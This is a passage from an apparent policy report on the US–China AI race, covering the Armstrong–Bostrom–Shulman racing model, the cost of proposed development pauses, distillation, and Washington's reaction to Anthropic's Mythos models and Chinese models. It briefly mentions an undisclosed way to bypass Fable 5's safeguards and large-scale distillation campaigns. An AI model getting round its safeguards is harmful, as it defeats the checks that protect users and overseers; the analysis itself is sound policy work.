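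This is an official line, not independent analysis, but it has some basis. Amodei does want to slow American AI while tightening chip controls, so that China stays behind. The Brussels Times adds that a slowdown would freeze the race while America is ahead, just as China's cheaper and faster-growing power supply is becoming more useful. Anthropic expects a large American lead to make Beijing more willing to negotiate, though Beijing could just as well become less willing to accept a freeze.

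### A model of racing teams

Nick Bostrom helped to write the standard formal model of this problem. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are simple:

1. Each team has a capability c, which the model draws at random between 0 and a maximum, µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
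3. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins.
4. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e is "enmity". If e = 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose all the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then succeed with probability s − Δ, so that is what winning is worth to it. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The second team has no reason to gamble as long as

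s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader therefore sets its safety level at Δ/e, capped at 1. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.8, the safety level is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. With a lead of 0.2, the chance is 80%. A smaller lead is more dangerous because the leader has to give up more precautions to keep the second team from overtaking it.

When e = 1, this matches Amodei's budget, and the leader can use exactly its lead for precautions. With less enmity, the budget is larger. At e = 0.5 it is twice the lead, because the second team would rather see a careful rival win than risk a disaster itself. Export controls could therefore leave the leader with no more room for safety than before, if they made the lead 50% larger but also increased enmity by 50%.

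The model's most surprising result concerns information. These are the chances of disaster for two teams when µ = 2, by Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 42% | 23% |

A team that knows nothing can't tell whether cutting a few precautions would change the result, and with these numbers cutting them isn't worth the risk. If it can see a rival just behind, it knows that a small cut might decide the race. Seeing a rival far behind would remove that pressure, but it wouldn't make the team any more careful, because a team that knows nothing already takes every precaution. When enmity is low and capability matters little, however, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's position than to know only their own.

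The link between a close rival and weaker precautions fits the United States and China well, and Sacks's "every month counts" is an example of it. The assumption that the first team takes everything is much more doubtful. It holds only if the lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage, since second place is still worth a lot in most markets. Trump accepted the assumption when he rejected a slowdown in September and said that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reported in *AI slow down*.

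Armstrong and colleagues also assume that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a badly controlled model from a losing lab could do great harm too. They also give every team the same enmity. If Chan is right that Beijing cares less than American labs about reaching AGI first, China may be less willing to take risks than the model implies.

The number of teams matters more than any of this. In the model, the leader's safety depends on how close its nearest rival is, and Anthropic's nearest rival is OpenAI. An eight-month lead over China does not let Anthropic slow down if OpenAI is three weeks behind. American labs can use the national lead to work on safety only if a rule or an agreement covers all of them. Amodei's plan includes such coordination, though he says some forms would be legally difficult without the government's help.

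The model's result about information is a poor guide to policy here, because teams in the model that lack information about their rivals have no particular fear of them. During the missile gap, American officials who couldn't count the Soviet launchers assumed there were many and built more missiles. Hiding CAISI's test results might have a similar effect. Also, nobody could verify a slowdown without sharing information.

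### What a wait of 60 to 90 days would cost

The simplest way to estimate the remaining lead is to subtract the delay from the current lead. Testers in 2026 put various Chinese models about three, five or eight months behind, depending on the model and the test. By this calculation, a wait of 60 to 90 days would shorten the lead by two to three months.

This probably overstates how much a single wait would slow a lab, because the lab could continue its research with older models in the meantime. But the waits would recur with every major new model. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, modelled their combined effect for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He generously assumed that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every improvement. In his model, the rule delayed the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation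 of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians of very wide ranges.

The table shows what would remain of the American lead if Chinese labs carried on at full speed.

| Chinese lag at the start | After a 60-day delay | After a 90-day delay | After a delay of 3.5–5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1 month | Level | China ahead by 0.5–2 months |
| 5 months | 3 months | 2 months | 0–1.5 months |
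| 8 months | 6 months | 5 months | 3–4.5 months |

The United States could easily stay in first place under the policy if the lag is eight months, but it would risk losing that place if the lag is three. Whether the policy looks safe could therefore depend on which test is used to measure the lag. The relevant figure is the forward-looking lag, but most published estimates are backward-looking.

No row in the table would cover the year or two that Amodei wanted in September. Lifland thinks even that is too little, because making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could get only through an agreement with China. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and resume it slowly if the negotiations failed. Amodei thinks good choices by companies and governments can make the risks very small much sooner.

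### Would Chinese labs keep their speed?

The table assumes that an American delay has no effect on Chinese progress, which is probably wrong because Chinese labs learn a lot from American ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese labs to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind the leader. Besides distilling American models, they can copy techniques that American labs have shown to work, and buy the same specialised training data a few months later at a much lower price.

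ChinaTalk puts Chinese labs six to seven months behind American ones and estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind without distillation. The estimate draws on work by the Institute for Progress, which found that American labs had about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. Based on past trends, that advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese labs make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months.

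The result depends heavily on the 16-fold advantage in computing power. That is four doublings, so each doubling adds about 3.25 months to the lead. But Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American lab has only about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart. At the same rate, that would give a lead of about six months, which is close to what testers find. On those numbers, distillation would have contributed very little.

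Suppose, as an illustration, that Chinese labs advanced at half their normal speed while American ones waited. A 90-day delay would then shorten the American lead by a month and a half instead of three months. Leads of three, five and eight months would shrink to 1.5, 3.5 and 6.5. Even after a five-month delay, the United States would still be half a month ahead if it had started with a three-month lead.

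However, Amodei's waiting period might not slow Chinese labs much at first. It limits how a developer uses a new model in its own research, but doesn't stop the developer from releasing it. If Anthropic released a model on the first day of the wait, Chinese labs could immediately distil it or use it for research that Anthropic couldn't yet do with it. The wait would affect them only when it delayed the next American model's release.

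Holding back releases would affect them sooner. ChinaTalk thinks this would probably preserve the real American lead and might even widen it. But it would cost American companies sales, and it wouldn't slow progress inside the labs, which is what worries Amodei.

Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defences against distillation have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%. If that lasts, the American lead should grow. But Chinese labs would then depend less on American releases, so each month of American delay would shorten the lead by closer to a full month. The defences may not keep working, because the code a model writes and the actions it takes on a user's computer remain visible even when its reasoning is hidden. Alibaba's campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in September, involved 151 million exchanges and targeted software engineering and other long tasks.

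Parrack gives another reason to think the United States could pace its AI development without losing its lead. It has about nine times China's AI computing power, so it could use twice as much as China for research and still have most of its chips left for safety work and customers. Rushing can also cause delays. In 2026, OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. But Parrack warns that the lead is of little use if China can steal a model's weights, and American labs aren't on course to stop a determined government from doing so.

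To answer Qian's question, Washington could calculate the lead it needs by multiplying the length of the planned delay by the fraction of their full speed at which Chinese labs would continue, then adding a margin in case testers have overestimated the lead. Estimates of the lead in 2026 ranged from about three months to eight, so a cautious margin would be the five-month difference. For a 90-day delay, the United States would need a lead of eight months if Chinese labs kept their full speed, or six and a half if they fell to half speed. For a one-year delay, it would need 17 months at full speed or 11 at half speed.

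## What would a clear foreign lead trigger?

If Chinese developers took the lead, the US government would probably speed up measures it was already planning, such as tighter chip controls, wider bans on Chinese AI in government, and even fewer rules for American labs. If a Chinese model only ranked first on a single leaderboard, the government would do little beyond issuing statements. It would probably move fastest if the leading Chinese model could also break into American computers, judging by how it reacted in 2026 to an American model with that ability.

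### The reaction to Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave access to only about 50 partners because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Harris and Cho's analysis for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. The same day, Bessent and Jerome Powell, the chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of Wall Street banks about the model at an urgent meeting in Washington, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell noted that officials could move that quickly partly because Anthropic had already been discussing the model with them.

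Rules took longer. On 21 May, Trump called off an order that would have set up government testing of advanced AI, hours before he was due to sign it. He said that the United States was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Fortune's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (2026).

The order he signed on 2 June was weaker. It asked officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would give the government access to models with advanced cyber skills for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. An earlier draft reportedly set that limit at 90 days. The published text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), states that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing. The order also gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening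 their cyber defences.

Ten days later the government imposed something close to licensing. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders. On 12 June the government sent Anthropic an export-control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including the company's own employees, from using either model. Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said the directive gave no details, but that officials apparently believed they had learned of a way to bypass safeguards.

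The government let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) pointed out that the European Union had lost access to Mythos only days after Anthropic offered it.

### Do officials respond more to danger or to rank?

Mythos showed officials a new danger but didn't change which country was ahead, while R1 and K3 seemed to change the ranking without showing much new danger.

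| Model | First federal reaction | First binding federal restriction on companies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 (20 January 2025) | Trump's "wake-up call" remark, after 7 days | H20 licence requirement, after 79 days. The idea was older |
| Mythos Preview (7 April 2026) | Meeting with bank chiefs, the same day | Export-control directive, after 66 days |
| Kimi K3 (16 July 2026) | Accusations and a sanctions threat, after about 6 days | Rule on rented chips, after 126 days. It had other causes too |

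The difference between 66 and 79 days is too small to mean much. The June directive is more revealing because it came three days after the release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and hurt a leading American company. After R1 and K3, by contrast, officials dropped most of the measures that American companies opposed. Giulia Neaher told Chen and LaMattina, in *How Frontier AI Models Reshape US-China Tech Race*, that Mythos had been a "concrete demonstration" that made a hands-off government stop and think.

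The government's response to Mythos is an imperfect guide to how it would respond to a stronger foreign model, though. Moonshot doesn't have to obey a letter from the Commerce Department, as an American company does. The administration had also been fighting Anthropic since February, which may have affected its response, although it reportedly asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 as well. MacCarthy (2026) also wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that officials acted partly because they suspected that people in China could use the American models to attack American infrastructure.

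Trump's decision of 21 May shows that staying ahead in AI mattered too. Washington seems to act in response to danger, but then limits measures that would slow American labs because it wants to keep its lead. A dangerous Chinese model would remove most of the conflict between safety and staying ahead, because Washington could restrict it without slowing Anthropic or OpenAI.

### The instruments

| Instrument | Legal basis | Main limit | If China were ahead |
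|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | International Emergency Economic Powers Act, 1977 | Exempts informational materials | Costs American users more |
| Supply-chain rules for information technology | 2019 executive order, based on the 1977 act | Can't recall downloaded weights | Costs American users more |
| Entity List | Export Control Reform Act, 2018 | Restricts supplies to a company, not use of its models | Weak if the leader uses Chinese chips |
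| Chip controls | Same 2018 act | Smuggling and Chinese retaliation | Strong while Chinese labs need American chips |
| Procurement bans | Defence acts and a 2018 procurement law | Cover only the government and its contractors | Leave the government with second-best models |
| Export controls on American models | National security and export-control powers | Hurt American developers and allies | Little left to protect |
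| Measures against distillation | Unsettled, with a bill pending | Hard to detect | Almost useless |
| Priority for AI supplies | Defense Production Act, 1950 | Can't supply a missing idea | More useful |
| Public funding and computing | Appropriations by Congress | Slow, and small beside private spending | More useful |
| Visas for researchers | Immigration law | Congress sets many of the limits | More useful |
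| Looser domestic rules | Executive orders, or Congress | Few federal rules left to remove | Popular, but of limited use |
| Talks with Beijing | The president's foreign-policy powers | Hard to verify | More to gain, less to offer |

Emergency powers are the fastest option, because the president can block dealings with foreign companies by signing an order once he has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat. But judges blocked Trump's 2020 orders against TikTok partly because the law exempts informational materials, and a company that hosts K3 could argue that the exemption also covers model weights.

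Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes two ways the Commerce Department has used its supply-chain powers. In June 2024 the department banned the antivirus software of one Russian company, Kaspersky, because Russian law obliged it to cooperate with the intelligence services. In January 2025 the department banned a whole category, certain technology for internet-connected cars, from any supplier under Chinese or Russian jurisdiction. An order against Moonshot alone would be quicker to write but would soon be out of date, because the best Chinese model often comes from a different company a few months later. A category rule would last longer, but officials would have to define which models it covers.

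The Entity List does little to stop Americans from using a listed company's models. Zhipu, for example, built some of the strongest Chinese models after it was added to the list, and the American coding tools Cursor and Windsurf have integrated them.

Procurement bans are the most established response. In the autumn of 2026, the Department of Homeland Security, the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence barred DeepSeek from federal purchasing under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order for civilian agencies, published on 20 October, also covers products that other companies developed with DeepSeek.

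The law on distillation is much less clear. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, Lohn (2026) testified that it was uncertain whether the laws on computer crime, digital copyright or economic espionage prohibited distillation.

### What loses force once China is ahead

Measures against distillation would lose the most value. They stop a follower from learning from the leader's answers, so they wouldn't help an American follower. A law against distillation might even hurt American labs if it discouraged them from distilling a better Chinese model.

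Controls on American models would also serve little purpose. The June directive kept foreigners from accessing Mythos, but they wouldn't need Mythos if they could get a better model from China.

A ban on Chinese models would hurt American companies more as the models improved. While American models are better, a company that gives up Kimi pays more but gets a model at least as good. If Kimi were better, the company would have to pay more for a worse model, while its competitors in Japan or Europe could keep using Kimi.

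Chip controls would keep more of their effect, because a leading Chinese lab would still have far less computing power than its American rivals. But if that lab had taken the lead using only Chinese chips, Washington would have lost most of its leverage. Giving American labs more computing power might not help much either, since the United States would have fallen behind despite having several times as much as China. American labs would probably be missing an idea, which is an argument for visas for foreign researchers. Lohn recommends them because the United States has a good record of keeping the researchers who come.

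The effect of a Chinese lead would also depend on whether the leading model had open weights. If it did, American labs could download it and build on it, which would immediately close part of the gap. K3's licence, however, requires companies that sell access to models and have revenue above $20 million a year to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. MacCarthy reported in July that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed. American labs would then have no access to the leading model's weights, as is the case for Chinese labs now.

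### Five kinds of lead

The percentages below are rough judgements. There have been only about ten comparable scares, and none of them is a close match.

| What happens | Most likely response | How fast | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model tops one public leaderboard | Statements, letters and a CAISI test, but no major new restriction | Days to weeks | High, about 85% |
| It leads broadly on held-out tests for several months | Tighter chip controls and a federal ban on Chinese models | Orders in one to four months, a law in about a year | Medium, about 70% |
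| It leads in cyberattacks | Emergency defence of American networks | Days to two months | High, about 90% |
| It leads in other military uses | Classified spending and new weapons programmes | Years | Low, about 50% |
| The lead is secret | No visible response | Until a leak or an incident | Medium, about 75% |

K3 has already topped a public leaderboard, for front-end coding, and the administration shelved the toughest proposals within weeks. Six foreign supercomputers took first place between 2002 and 2020, and only the Earth Simulator led to a law of its own, more than two years later. A narrow ban on one company's products is still possible, as happened to DeepSeek. But R1 had also caused a huge fall in share prices, and its Arena ranking alone would probably not have led to a ban.

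A broad foreign lead in AI lasting several months would be unprecedented. The nearest comparison is Sputnik, after which the government set up ARPA in four months and passed its main laws in ten or eleven. A similar timetable is likely for AI because much of the drafting is done. In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two House committees recommended extending the restrictions on DeepSeek to all Chinese models in federal systems and contract work, and removing such models from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reported that senators had bills that would let Congress review licences for chip sales, track chips after export, and compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American controls on chipmaking equipment.

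Congress usually passes such measures in the annual defence act, which in 2025 became law in December. A foreign lead that emerged in spring could therefore lead to a law the same year, but if it emerged in November, the law might take 13 months.

Other responses to a broad lead are less likely. A ban on American companies hosting Chinese models has perhaps a 25% chance, because so many American companies would want to use the best model. A crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project has perhaps a 15% chance. Chan told Congress that the four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026. Federal commitments to the Genesis Mission come to less than 1% of that. Amodei's waiting period would very probably fail, since Trump shelved a milder idea in May, when he thought the United States was ahead.

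If a Chinese model led in cyberattacks, officials could reuse much of what they did after Mythos. They could summon banks and utilities within days and order civilian agencies to fix the most dangerous flaws within weeks. But they couldn't switch the model off. Neaher pointed out that even a ban on open models would work only inside the United States.

Defence would be difficult even with prompt action. Lohn warned that the hard part is installing fixes on systems that can't easily be restarted, and that attackers can study a published fix to find the flaw it repairs. The government would also have to decide whether to give more defenders access to American models with fewer restrictions. Duncan reports in *As China advances in AI, Trump faces a new test* that when attackers targeted Hugging Face in July, the company used a Chinese model because it found that the safeguards on commercial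 AI tools hindered its defence.

A lead in military planning, drones or intelligence analysis would be much harder to see. Without a war or a very revealing exercise, officials would have to rely on intelligence estimates. Each armed service would have a reason to prefer the estimate that justified its own budget, as happened with estimates of Soviet missiles.

A secret lead would trigger no response if nobody in Washington knew about it. If the intelligence agencies knew and the public didn't, officials would probably do fairly little. U.S. officials expected a Soviet satellite in 1957 and barely reacted until it was in orbit. They might still shift classified funding or tighten chip controls without giving the real reason.

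American officials would also have trouble confirming the lead. The June order set up a classified process for testing models' cyber skills, but it can't be used on a Chinese model that nobody outside the lab has. Lohn told the commission that China would have to steal Mythos to learn what the model could do, and American agencies would face the same problem with an unreleased Chinese model. Officials who suspected a lead but couldn't confirm it might prepare for the worst, as their predecessors did during the missile gap.

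### What would hold Washington back

Many American companies depend on Chinese models. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of companies' use of AI through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. The House investigation found that Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, had built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, and that DoorDash had approved several families of Chinese models. These companies would resist a ban, and the industry's large firms were already divided over one in July.

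The administration also has to consider Beijing's reaction. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. The Next Web reported that the administration then held off to avoid a confrontation. China could stop exporting minerals that American manufacturers need, and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the November chip rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The two countries' trade truce lasts until January 2027, so this restraint could end before a foreign model takes the lead.

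Talks continued in the same weeks. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement was easy to reach in one respect, because neither country had to give up its position in the race.

Courts would probably restrain a general ban more than a procurement ban. Anthropic's two lawsuits over the Pentagon's actions show the difference. On 27 August 2026 a federal judge permanently blocked the order that military contractors stop doing business with the company. On 25 September an appeals court let the Pentagon keep removing Anthropic's products from its own systems. Moonshot would have weaker constitutional rights than Anthropic, but American companies that host or use its models could sue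 too. A law would be more likely than an executive order to survive a court challenge. The Supreme Court upheld a law against TikTok in 2025, after lower courts had blocked Trump's earlier orders against it.

### What would speed things up

An incident would probably have the greatest effect on policy. The Commerce Department had delayed new chip curbs for months, but the rule on rented chips came out within days of Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had faced scrutiny over his ties to a Chinese businesswoman who had run Megaspeed. A serious cyberattack that used a Chinese model could end a much longer policy debate just as quickly.

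A fall in share prices could push the government toward a ban on Chinese models or away from one. AI companies account for much of the stock market's rise under Trump, as The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models* noted. If a better Chinese model threatened their profits, these companies would have a strong case for protection. But investors could take a ban as a sign that American labs couldn't compete, which would make officials more cautious.

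Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). They will be able to hold hearings on whether Trump lost the lead, much as Lyndon Johnson used hearings to challenge Eisenhower after Sputnik. The 2028 presidential election will also give both parties a reason to look tough. Divided government could make major laws harder to pass, although controls on China have supporters in both parties.

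### Forecasts

Most forecasts made in 2026 are about when China will match a particular American model, not when it will take the lead. In July Rob Lee of the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training centre, told Duncan that a Chinese open-weight model would match Mythos by the end of the year. Neaher expected open models to reach that level between April and July 2027.

Lee may turn out to be nearly right. Epoch AI found in mid-October that the best open-weight model, which was Chinese, was six to seven months behind on cyber. That puts it about level with the American frontier of mid-March to mid-April. Anthropic released Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the estimate is too rough to show whether the Chinese model had matched it. By mid-October, Anthropic had released stronger models.

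Predictions of an actual overtaking have a poor record. Eric Schmidt expected China to surpass the United States by 2025, and it didn't.

If Chinese models are L months behind American ones and improve r times as fast, they catch up after L/(r − 1) months. At 1.25 times the American pace, they would close a three-month lag in 12 months, a five-month lag in 20, and an eight-month lag in 32. Counting from December 2026, China would catch up between December 2027 and August 2029. The chip rule and the new defences against distillation make a faster Chinese pace less likely in the near term.

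Forecasts of the American response differ too. Chris McGuire predicted in the summer of 2026 that the United States would ban Chinese models within a year. Dean Ball, a strategist at OpenAI, instead expected officials to use warnings and "regulatory risk", which would frighten banks and other regulated companies but not the big cloud providers. Up to early December, Ball's forecast fitted events better, since the government had banned DeepSeek from federal purchasing but hadn't stopped private companies from using Chinese models.

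### The case for doing little

The best response to a lead on public tests may be to do very little. American labs release new models every few months, so one of them could retake the lead before Washington finished drafting a rule. This happened with the Earth Simulator law, which Bush signed after an American machine had regained first place. If the Chinese model had open weights, American companies could use it in the meantime.

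Acting hastily can also do harm. The June directive took two of the best American models away from everyone who was using them to find and fix flaws. Chatham House criticised it for confusing investors and weakening cooperation with allies. MacCarthy thinks it will also make other countries reluctant to give up Chinese models, because they have seen Washington suddenly cut off access to American ones.

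Chan supports the existing chip controls but told Congress that most of the effort should go into American AI. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing all models, American and Chinese, for a few serious dangers and allowing companies to sell those that pass. That would deal with a dangerous Chinese model whether or not it was ahead of American models.

The case for restraint is weakest for cyberattacks, where a delay of a few weeks could matter. It is also weak if the leader can use its model to speed up its own research, because a small lead might then keep growing. Chip controls take years to have their full effect, so a government that waited for proof of a lasting Chinese lead would tighten them late.

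Even a government that planned to do little would need to know quickly what a new Chinese model could do. *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, written by a former leader of AI diplomacy at the State Department, reports that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but that the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. The paper estimates that regular testing would cost $60 million a year.
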